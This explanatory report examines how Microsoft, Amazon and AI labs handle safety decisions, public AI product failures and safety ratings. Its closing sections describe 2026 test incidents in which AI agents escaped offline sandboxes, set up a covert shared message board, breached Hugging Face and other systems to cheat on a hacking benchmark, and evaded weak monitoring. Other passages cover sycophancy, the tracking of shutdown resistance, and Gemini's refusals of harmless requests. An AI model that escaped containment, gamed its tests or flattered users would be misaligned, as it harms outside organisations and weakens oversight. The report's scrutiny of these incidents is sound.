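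Labs adopted formal handling of reported weaknesses from enterprise security, a practice that bears directly on catastrophic risk. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic committed to deadlines for responding to these reports. It also began developing a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating ways around a model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. The scale rates a bypass by how much capability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily it could be weaponised and how easily others could discover it, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic also planned a programme for outside researchers to report bypasses.

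Software companies have long handled security flaws this way, and Shane Jones wanted something similar from Microsoft when he reported problems with DALL·E 3. A severity scale gives a distributor and a lab an agreed way to decide whether a fault justifies withdrawing a model. Amazon and Anthropic had no such scale in June, when Amazon thought a bypass was serious enough to take to the White House and Anthropic thought it was too minor to justify a recall.

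## Microsoft and Amazon build their own models, 2025 to 2026: who makes the safety decisions in-house

When Microsoft bought access to OpenAI's models, it gave up at least one safety decision, namely whether and how cautiously to train AGI or anything more capable. Until October 2025, its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing such systems, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Executive Vows To Halt AI Work If It Imperils Humanity*. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models, said Microsoft had essentially given up that right in exchange for OpenAI's latest products.

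Microsoft now builds more of its own models, and Amazon has its own Nova models. If buying models took safety decisions away from these companies' reviewers, the reviewers should have more to decide when the companies build their own.

Microsoft brought model-building in-house partly by absorbing a lab, and some of its current decision-makers came from the labs. Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, joined in early 2024, after Microsoft had acquired the intellectual property and much of the staff of his startup, Inflection AI.

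Microsoft introduced seven models in June 2026, including MAI-Thinking-1, a medium-sized reasoning model. The others generate images, speech or computer code, or transcribe recordings, according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft Is Exploiting Legal Fears to Sell Its Powerful New AI Model*. By September, the website for Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* showed newer versions of several of them. Most are specialised tools, and Microsoft markets MAI-Thinking-1 as a strong model at a "mid-weight price", so the company has probably not yet had to make the hardest safety decisions, such as what to do with a model that can break into well-defended networks.

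Building its own image models let Microsoft retrain them itself. The teams behind MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2 focused their safety work on explicit violence, nudity and child safety, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Shane Jones had complained about similar pictures from DALL·E 3, which only OpenAI could retrain. MAI-Image-2 now runs in Bing Image Creator.

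### Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework

Microsoft published its safety framework in February 2025 and revised it a year later. The 2026 edition of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers five dangerous capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy, which includes doing AI research; loss of human control; and manipulation of people on a large scale. The review works as follows:

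1. Staff screen a model with general tests of skills such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. They do this during the main stage of training, after it, after further training, and again before release. They repeat the screening at least every six months.
2. If the model shows frontier capabilities, staff test it for the dangerous ones. They try to bring out its full ability by training it further, improving their prompts or giving it tools.
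3. They rate the model low, medium, high or critical for each capability.
4. If it rates high or critical, they add safeguards and test it again until it rates medium or lower.
5. They send a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, who make the final decision or delegate it.

The first step could miss a model that is dangerous in only one field. For example, a model trained mainly on biology might help someone make a pathogen even if it doesn't do well on tests of general reasoning. Microsoft intends to replace these tests with more direct ones as the science improves.

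Microsoft has not yet set risk levels for loss of control or manipulation, the two capabilities it added in 2026. It is still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept. For example, it now tracks whether a model might resist shutdown but has not defined a result that would trigger the extra safeguards. The transparency report therefore says the 2026 revision made no "shifts in operational policy".

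The framework also leaves out most of the models Microsoft sells from other companies. It covers Microsoft's own frontier models, and other companies' models only if Microsoft has substantially retrained them. Retraining counts as substantial if it takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If Microsoft doesn't know how much that was, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Few adjustments to a finished model would need that much computing.

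An OpenAI model that Microsoft resells unchanged therefore appears to fall outside the framework. If MAI-Thinking-1 had GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, Microsoft would have to add safeguards until the model rated medium or lower and get executives to approve its release. No published rule clearly requires the same when Microsoft buys Astra. The Responsible AI Standard still applies to the product around the model, but this difference is good evidence that buying a model moves a safety decision to the lab.

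Microsoft leaves other harms, such as bias and risks that depend on local laws or culture, to its broader responsible-AI programme. Its Chief Responsible AI Officer, Natasha Crampton, reviews changes to the framework before Microsoft adopts them, but executive officers, whom the framework does not name, approve releases. These officers may be Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, who lead the Responsible AI Council.

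Microsoft makes safety decisions about its in-house models without another company's involvement. The Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed GPT-4, was a joint body with OpenAI. It did not prevent the India test, but OpenAI had its own reasons to object. An employee who objects to an in-house model has to persuade Microsoft's management or board of directors, and neither is independent of the company's plans for the model.

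### Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework

Amazon sets one threshold for each of three dangers, instead of Microsoft's four levels. A model crosses a threshold if it could do one of the following:

- help someone who isn't an expert reliably make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- help a moderately skilled hacker find valuable new security flaws and automate attacks that exploit them
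- replace human researchers entirely in developing frontier models that pose severe risks

Amazon first tests the limits of what a model can do, then whether its safeguards work. Its methods include uplift studies, which are controlled trials that compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. If the model crosses a threshold, Amazon will not release it until the model has adequate safeguards.

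Amazon told the OECD that it uses this framework to classify the risks of its Nova models. It assessed Nova Premier in all three areas. Amazon's rule forbids releasing a model that crosses a threshold unless it has safeguards, so Amazon must have judged that the Nova models it sells on Bedrock either stayed below the thresholds or had adequate safeguards.

Security staff have a larger role at Amazon than at Microsoft. If a model crosses a threshold, the team that tests it must tell the senior vice president in charge of the model's developers, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then approves the safeguards and makes a "go/no-go decision". Every software and AI project must also pass a security and safety review by a central security team.

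Amazon's review is the nearest thing to a veto in either company's framework, because a project that fails it presumably can't go ahead. It is less clear how well the review guards against catastrophic misuse. Amazon describes it in an appendix that takes up three of the document's eight pages and deals mainly with keeping intruders out of the company's systems. Like the labs' security audits, the review may not test what a model can do.

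Amazon's framework, like Microsoft's, covers the company's own models. When Amazon's researchers found a weakness in Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the framework had no procedure for it, because Anthropic had built the model. This may partly explain why the decision about what to do went to Amazon's chief executive and then to the White House.

### The draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct

On September 14, 2026, Microsoft AI published draft rules for how its models should behave. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Suleyman told Reuters it was a constitution of sorts for Microsoft's future models (The Indian Express, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*).

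Under the draft, the Code takes priority over instructions from the business running a model, and the business's instructions take priority over the user's. Neither the business nor the user can override the bans on helping with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyberattacks, child sexual abuse or mass surveillance of civilians. Models must also accept correction and shutdown, stay within their authorised task, and never hide records of their actions from human auditors, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that if a model can't finish a task without breaking a rule, it must fail the task.

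None of this applied to Microsoft's models when the draft Code came out, and Microsoft had not trained them on it. The company planned to consult the public for six weeks, publish a revised version by the end of the year and use that version to guide development from 2027.

The early press coverage quoted no outside critics, but Microsoft listed several weaknesses itself. It asked whether "human flourishing" was concrete enough, how the rules should work when several AI agents interact, and where the language was "too loose to evaluate", according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*.

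The hardest problem is getting a model to follow the rules, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks works against a rule that it should sometimes fail them. The Code will matter only if Microsoft tests whether its models break the rules and delays those that do. Microsoft promises safety evaluations and reviews before and after release, but its existing executives would still decide whether to delay a model.

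Microsoft acknowledges that approved organisations in areas such as defensive cybersecurity and national security may need capabilities that ordinary settings don't allow. It would then have to choose those customers carefully, as OpenAI does with its cyber models.

Anthropic had published a constitution for Claude years earlier, so a lab was first here too. Anthropic is uncertain whether Claude could have moral status, whereas Microsoft asserts that its models are not conscious and rejects any claim that they deserve welfare or rights. Microsoft accepts that the science is unsettled but argues that training models to imitate consciousness would make them harder to control.

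### Comparison with the labs' frameworks

| | Microsoft | Amazon | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Four risk levels for three capabilities; none yet for two more | One for each of three capabilities | Two for each of three capabilities | For weapons, AI research and autonomy, as of late 2025 |
| Outside testing | Microsoft's experts decide when and how | Specialist firms and academics; no minimum | Four outside groups have agreed access to internal models | METR has had nearly the same access as staff |
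| When development must stop | If Microsoft can't sufficiently reduce a risk | No condition stated | If a model is Critical, until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards | No promise to stop if Anthropic lacks a significant lead |

Microsoft's written promise to pause is now stronger than Anthropic's. Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, whatever its competitors are doing. It retained this promise in the February 2026 edition of its policy, the same month Anthropic dropped its own pledge. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, urged Anthropic to restore it.

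Suleyman made a similar promise in December 2025, saying that Microsoft would not continue developing a system that could "run away from us". Microsoft has given up little to keep that promise so far, because other companies' models are closer to posing that danger. Anthropic gave up its pledge while competing to build the world's most capable models, and Microsoft has not yet had to choose whether to keep its promise in that position.

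Competitors can still affect Microsoft's ratings indirectly. Its reviewers consider how much more help a model gives than tools people already have, including models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon also compares a model's help with weapons or cyberattacks to the help that is publicly available. If another company releases a dangerous model, a similar one from Microsoft or Amazon adds less new danger and could get a lower rating. This is defensible because withholding a model does little good if people can already get the same help elsewhere. But OpenAI must say so publicly if it relaxes its safeguards because of a competitor, while Microsoft's and Amazon's assessments could change even if their published rules stay the same.

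Microsoft's promise on outside testing is looser now than it was before the company had frontier models to test. In July 2023, it promised that independent experts would red-team any new and highly capable model it "may train itself in the future" (Microsoft, 2023). Under the 2026 framework, Microsoft can decide that a model needs only an outside expert's review of tests the company has already run. Staff who are independent of the model's developers choose the experts, which is a useful protection, and Microsoft reports working with ten firms on general AI risks and red-teaming over the past year.

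The labs' thresholds are also vague. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Anthropic gave a detailed list of worrying weapons capabilities only to selected organisations in late 2025, and wrote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. Microsoft and Amazon also rely on terms such as "meaningful uplift" and "material uplift", which leave much to the judgement of whoever reads the test results.

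### What Microsoft and Amazon took from the labs

The timing suggests that an international agreement first prompted Microsoft and Amazon to publish safety frameworks. In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, they and 14 other companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Microsoft published its framework that February and says it stems from these commitments. Amazon also cites them but promises only not to deploy such a model, although in Seoul it had also agreed not to develop one.

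The commitments explain why the companies published frameworks in early 2025, but not where the contents came from. The labs had already published theirs by then. METR (2025) compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in August 2024, and in March 2025 looked for the same components in nine other policies, including Microsoft's and Amazon's. Both companies take part in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes biological thresholds as slight variations on the question of whether a model could significantly help people with little scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological threat.

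Microsoft's framework is especially close to OpenAI's. It requires a model to be rated medium risk or lower after safeguards, which was OpenAI's rule when it released GPT-4o in 2024. Both companies also classify helping an expert create a highly dangerous new biological threat as Critical. Microsoft may have arrived at this without copying OpenAI's published policy, because the two companies had been agreeing on thresholds for their joint board since 2021. Amazon had less history of this kind and got advice on its framework from METR, the group Anthropic had thanked in 2023.

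Microsoft and Amazon already knew how to run a review without the labs' help. Microsoft added its tests to an existing responsible-AI programme with internal audits and board oversight, while Amazon relied on its security teams. This experience could be valuable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the median developer scored only 20% on risk governance, although combining the industry's best commitments would have scored 75%. The study suggests that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries more easily than methods for analysing AI risks, which are still being developed.

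So Microsoft and Amazon mostly adopted the labs' questions and had their own managers answer them. The Seoul commitments set a deadline for this. By 2026 legislation was also shaping the rules. Microsoft attributes that year's revision to the EU's code of practice and new laws in California and New York, and it now screens any model that those laws cover.

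## Public failures of products built by incumbents and by labs

Most of Microsoft's own models date from 2026, so they have little public record. Google and Meta have released AI products built on their own models since 2023. Several of these products failed in public, as did products from OpenAI and xAI. If incumbents' reviewers protect users better than labs do, incumbents' products should have done less harm than labs' products, or the incumbents should have fixed them faster.

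### Why counting incidents misleads

A fair comparison includes how severe the harm was, how many people the product reached, whether the company could have foreseen the fault, who found it, and how long the company took to fix it. A count of incidents leaves out these factors and makes widely used products look worse than those with few users.

A product that fails less often can still produce more incidents if it answers far more queries. AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. According to Google's *AI Overviews*, the company found content that violated its policies in fewer than one in 7 million distinct queries. If the rate were exactly one in 7 million and the product answered 700 million queries a day, it would produce 100 violations a day. A small chatbot that misbehaved ten times as often but answered only 7 million queries a day would produce 10.

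Famous products also attract people who want them to fail. Google said that many of the embarrassing screenshots of AI Overviews were fake, including some about depression and smoking while pregnant, and that some people seemed to be typing nonsense to provoke errors. Google had an interest in saying this, but a count of failures based on screenshots would have included any fakes.

Incident databases help researchers find cases, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they don't record how often people used a product without harm. They also count very different events equally. The OECD's database has one entry for Microsoft blocking prompts that copied Disney's branding and another, cited in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for hackers stealing source code and training data from the French lab Mistral.

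### Eight failures compared

In each of these cases, the company that built the model also ran the product, so no separate distributor could have caused or caught the fault.

| Failure | Builder | Worst reported harm | People exposed | Earlier warning | Found by | Time until the company acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard's launch error, February 2023 | Google | A wrong fact | Viewers of a demo | Executives had named this risk in December 2022 | Outsiders | Not established |
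| Gemini's images, February 2024 | Google | Offensive and false history | Gemini's users, number unknown | None established | Users | About three weeks after launch |
| AI Overviews, May 2024 | Google | Bad advice | Hundreds of millions | Google had warned of AI errors in February | Users | About two weeks after launch |
| Chatbot rules on minors, August 2025 | Meta | Romantic conversations with children | Young users, number unknown | A parents' group and the press, by April 2025 | Reuters | Within two weeks of Reuters' questions |
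| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | OpenAI | Support for delusions | Up to 500 million a week | Some testers thought the model felt wrong | Users and OpenAI's monitoring | About three days; full withdrawal took about five |
| ChatGPT and users in crisis | OpenAI | Deaths, according to families | An unknown share of ChatGPT's users | OpenAI already tested answers about suicide | Families and others | No single fix |
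| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | xAI | Praise for Hitler | Users of X | Grok's racist posts in May 2025 | Users | 16 hours |
| Grok's sexualised images, early 2026 | xAI | Sexual images of real people, including children | People pictured in about 3 million images | Images of Taylor Swift in August 2025 | Users and researchers | At least 11 days, for a partial fix |

### Google's three failures

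When Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023, only selected "trusted testers" could use it (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). Google's own demo contained an error about the James Webb Space Telescope. The error cost Alphabet's shareholders a great deal of money but harmed almost nobody else. Anyone who looked up the answer before Google published the demo could have caught it.

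Google caused Gemini's image failure while trying to prevent a different harm. It had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, so that a request for a picture of someone walking a dog wouldn't always produce a person of the same ethnicity. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that the tuning failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Gemini had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini produced images of Black Vikings and apparently refused to picture white people.

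Reviewers checking an image generator for fairness usually look for groups it leaves out, and Gemini would have done well on that test. They would have needed to request historical scenes to find the fault. Surprisingly, either nobody did so or nobody acted on the results. Google suspended pictures of people the same week the images went viral, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

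In his apology, Raghavan warned that Gemini would make mistakes and recommended relying on Google Search instead. Less than three months later, Google put AI-written answers at the top of Search for everyone in the United States. The company expected the answers to reach hundreds of millions of people within about a week and more than a billion by the end of the year, according to Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon*.

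Within days, AI Overviews was suggesting glue to keep cheese on pizza, an idea that PPC Land traces to an old forum post. Google said that the summaries generally repeated bad sources instead of inventing facts. When asked how many rocks a person should eat, the system found almost no serious writing on the subject and used a satirical article that a geological software company had republished.

Google had red-teamed the feature, tried it on typical queries and tested it on a portion of real searches. Those tests find common faults well, but practically no one had asked Google about eating rocks. After the errors spread, the company made more than a dozen changes, such as using less satire and fewer forum posts. Its figure of one violation in 7 million queries covers harmful or obscene content, so it probably leaves out many answers that were merely wrong.

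### Meta's written rules

Meta's failure came from its own rules rather than a malfunction. Its internal standards allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", Reuters revealed in a report carried by Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document, which ran to more than 200 pages.

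The standards prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable but allowed a chatbot to praise a child's attractiveness. Somebody evidently chose this limit deliberately, and it was indefensible. More testing would not have helped, because a chatbot that flirted with a child would have met the standards.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the passages were erroneous and contradicted the company's policies, and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He didn't explain how the passages got through so many approvals. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, but had not revised others that Reuters questioned.

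Meta had reason to know about the danger. In April 2025 the group ParentsTogether Action had warned that Meta's chatbots could engage in sexual role-play with teenagers, according to Common Dreams. Senator Markey's office says he wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about AI chatbots in September 2023.

Two people told Reuters that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for releasing digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. Court filings unsealed in January 2026 alleged that he had personally approved minors' access to romantic chatbots despite staff warnings, which Meta called a selective reading of its documents. If these accounts are right, Meta's reviewers faced the same kind of pressure from their superiors as Google's did over Bard.

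### OpenAI's flattering update and users in crisis

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A fault that seriously affected one user in 100,000 would have affected 5,000 people.

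OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the failure in unusual detail. For this update, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores that reward a model's answers during reinforcement learning. People tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that adding the ratings and making several other changes that had each looked beneficial on their own had together weakened the main score that kept flattery in check.

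OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this "the wrong call". The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it before release. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and OpenAI checked separately whether the model would help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

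OpenAI noticed the problem that Sunday and changed the model's instructions the same night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to block future launches over a model's behaviour even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement. This would give testers more influence than Google's Bard reviewers had, if executives keep the promise when usage figures look good.

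It is harder to judge how ChatGPT treats people in crisis, because much of the evidence comes from lawsuits. Adam Raine, who was 16, killed himself in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that the chatbot linked to expert help but also encouraged him.

OpenAI already tested how its models answered questions about suicide, but it had not anticipated how much people would depend on the answers. That May, it wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", and that this had not been a primary focus. OpenAI later told the Future of Life Institute that since GPT-5.3 it had run "dynamic" mental-health tests before releases.

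OpenAI's staff did sometimes recognise the danger. Twelve employees reportedly flagged a user's conversations as a sign of imminent harm to others and recommended telling the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. Eight months later, in Tumbler Ridge, the user killed eight people and injured nearly 30. OpenAI said the conversations had not met its threshold for a credible or imminent plan. Sam Altman apologised after the shooting, and the company made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible.

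Incumbents face similar allegations. In 2026 a father sued Google, alleging that Gemini had drawn his 36-year-old son into a romantic relationship and driven him to suicide. Google replied that Gemini had told the son it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times. That may be true, but ChatGPT also gave Raine links to sources of help, so a referral alone is poor evidence that a safeguard worked.

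### xAI's two failures with Grok

On July 8, 2025, days after Elon Musk promoted an improvement to Grok, the chatbot posted antisemitic replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that xAI blamed "deprecated code" that made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X's users. The news agency JNS reported that the code was active for 16 hours and that xAI said the underlying model did not cause the posts.

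If that is right, xAI could fix the problem quickly because it only had to change the software around the model, as Microsoft did when it limited Bing's conversations after the Sydney episode. xAI also announced that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). This suggests that xAI had not been checking Grok's posts effectively, even though Tay had failed nine years earlier.

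The Decoder was sceptical of xAI's explanation. Musk had said he wanted to train Grok on "politically incorrect facts", and xAI had published little about how it trained the model. Even if a coding mistake set off the posts, it may not have been the only reason Grok was prone to them.

Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one 24-hour period, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the Future of Life Institute. Researchers estimated that it made about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 that depicted children.

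On January 4, 2026, xAI responded by warning users that they would face consequences for making illegal content. It did not explain why Grok had complied with the requests. On January 15 it announced measures to stop Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. People could still make such images in the separate Grok app and share them on X. xAI could have acted faster by stopping Grok from making any pictures of people, as Google had done with Gemini over a far less serious fault.

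### Which kind of review should have caught them

Frontier risk assessment would not have caught any of the eight failures, because none involved a catastrophic capability. Most were matters for responsible-AI review. GPT-4o's flattery is a partial exception, because a single flattering answer breaks no obvious rule and a reviewer might recognise the harm only after seeing many conversations.

Incumbents should therefore have been best prepared to prevent these kinds of failure. Yet Google's testing missed the faults in AI Overviews, and Meta's reviewers approved the rules that caused the harm. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem but had no test to support their concern. xAI may have had little review at all, as the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

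These cases are weak evidence of how well frontier risk assessment works, because almost all of them involve everyday harms. The misuse of Claude in September 2025 was closer to what that assessment is for. Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic's safeguards did not prevent the attacks, but the company found the campaign itself, banned the accounts and published a report, although critics wanted more technical evidence.

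### Independent safety ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, compares company practice more broadly than a list of failures can. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies against fixed standards in the areas they each knew, and the institute averaged their grades. A B is worth 3 points, a C is worth 2, and so on.

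| Company | Type | Overall score | Current harms | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lab | 2.66 | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | Lab | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Incumbent | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | Incumbent | 1.32 | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | Lab | 0.88 | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Incumbent | 0.87 | C- | D- |
| xAI | Lab | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Lab | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | Lab | 0.33 | F | F |

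The six labs average 1.21 points, slightly below the three incumbents' 1.40. Among the American companies alone, the labs average 1.86, slightly above the incumbents' 1.67. Both gaps are about a fifth of a letter grade, while two of the American labs, Anthropic and xAI, are two full grades apart.

The grades for current harms follow the same pattern. OpenAI and Google each got a C, and the worst grades among American companies went to one lab, xAI, and one incumbent, Meta. Both groups have also retreated from earlier promises. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

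The scores are given to two decimal places but are much less precise than that. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The institute relied mainly on public information and could not verify companies' claims, so a company can improve its score by publishing better documents. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth partly because its safety framework was more detailed, though it still got a D- for current harms.

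The harm grades depend heavily on standard tests of the models, which the institute describes as a minimum, not a full picture. It is also hard to decide which company a harm should count against. The institute listed lawsuits over Character.AI's chatbots under Google because the plaintiffs called Google a co-creator. Google replied that Character.AI was a separate company that designed its own models. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer had founded Character.AI after Google refused to release their chatbot, so Google's caution did not keep the technology private for long.

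Even with these problems, an error large enough to close the gap between Anthropic and xAI seems unlikely, but a small error could reverse the ranking of labs and incumbents. The rankings within each group can also change quickly. In December 2025 xAI was fourth and Meta sixth, according to Fortune (2025). By July xAI had fallen to seventh, although neither company had moved from one group to the other.

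The eight failures are consistent with the ratings on this point. Google and OpenAI both missed faults in testing and withdrew or changed the product soon after users complained. xAI had already been warned about sexual images but did not stop its app from making them. The cases are too few and too notorious to show which group harms more people. But they don't support the idea that a product is safer because an incumbent built it, and Meta's rules are a strong counterexample.

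The index doesn't grade Microsoft or Amazon, so it can't measure what a distributor's own checks add. Its grades suggest that choosing a supplier is an important safety decision. Microsoft sells both Claude and Grok, and the difference between their developers' grades is far larger than the average difference between buying from a lab and building in-house.

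## AI agents that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026: how labs, incumbents and distributors responded

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the break-in, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack.

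Anthropic, Meta and Google also had models break into outside systems during tests in 2026. In all, two labs and two incumbents had similar failures within a few months, each while testing a model it had built.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents must find and exploit flaws in software. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on public sale that month. OpenAI had set up the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to message one another through a shared internal service. They then got online and searched other companies' systems for the test's answers.

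OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages, so impossible or nearly impossible problems seem to have driven much of the hacking. Most agents had already found the answer they needed by cheating. They kept going because a published description of the test suggested that the scoring would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

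The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into a system belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company. Inside OpenAI's own network, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its intrusion detection tool. OpenAI said its customers' data was not affected.

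### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and agents on the internet when they should have been offline. On June 27 a security alert led staff to the message board again, but the on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop.

The agents' activity caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI's security team opened an investigation the next day, closed one route the agents had used and rebuilt the damaged service. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, but the leaders handling the problem did not know that the board existed or how significant the agents' communication was. They let the tests resume, and the agents had built a new board by July 8. OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19, more than three weeks after the June alert and three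 days after Hugging Face told the public about the attack.

OpenAI also had safeguards that it had not applied to this test. When it later gave the model the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get, the model's tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The company already monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is somewhat flattering, because OpenAI had improved its monitors after studying this incident.

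OpenAI concluded that training may also have made the research model more likely to hack its way to an answer in July. In one training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and some got high scores for doing so.

### How the incidents became public

| Company | What its agents reached | When it happened | When it became public | Who disclosed it first |
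|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and a customer of Modal Labs | July | July 16 | Hugging Face; OpenAI followed on July 21 |
| OpenAI | A public chatbot, from a training run meant to be offline | September 20 | September 25 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | From April | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Meta | An outside system | Before a model's release | August 5 | Meta |
| Google | An outside system | May | September | The press; Google then confirmed it |

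OpenAI quickly admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack once it knew. It linked its agents to the attack on July 20, notified Hugging Face and made a public statement the next day. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. However, Hugging Face had already spent days dealing with an attacker it could not identify.

Anthropic disclosed its three intrusions nine days after OpenAI's admission. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that they had occurred in misconfigured tests going back to April. Google took the longest to acknowledge its case publicly, waiting about four months, until after journalists had reported it. Google had far more experience than either lab in handling security incidents at a large company, so experience alone evidently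 doesn't produce prompt disclosure.

OpenAI was much slower in another case. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) mentions that an experimental OpenAI model accessed a database in Australia's public health system. The data came from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI apparently did not tell Australian officials for weeks, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). The government could not check for damage or warn the people whose records it held until it knew about the access, whereas Hugging Face had at least detected its own intruder.

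Outside testers had similar trouble. In early August the UK AI Security Institute reported that new models from Anthropic and OpenAI had acted on the internet without authorisation during one of its routine cyber tests, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026). The institute specialises in this work and has no product to release, so commercial haste only partly explains the incidents. The tests themselves had also become hard to contain.

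### OpenAI's pauses and who decided on them

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who made, announced or explained it |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Let the cyber test continue after an alert | On-call staff made it |
| July 19 | Began stopping the cyber tests, then research runs in which frontier models could run code or use the internet | OpenAI |
| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Sam Altman announced it |
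| August 28 | Restarted a large reinforcement learning run | OpenAI |
| September 25 | Reported the chatbot incident, after which it stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | OpenAI |
| September 28 | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems, explained it |

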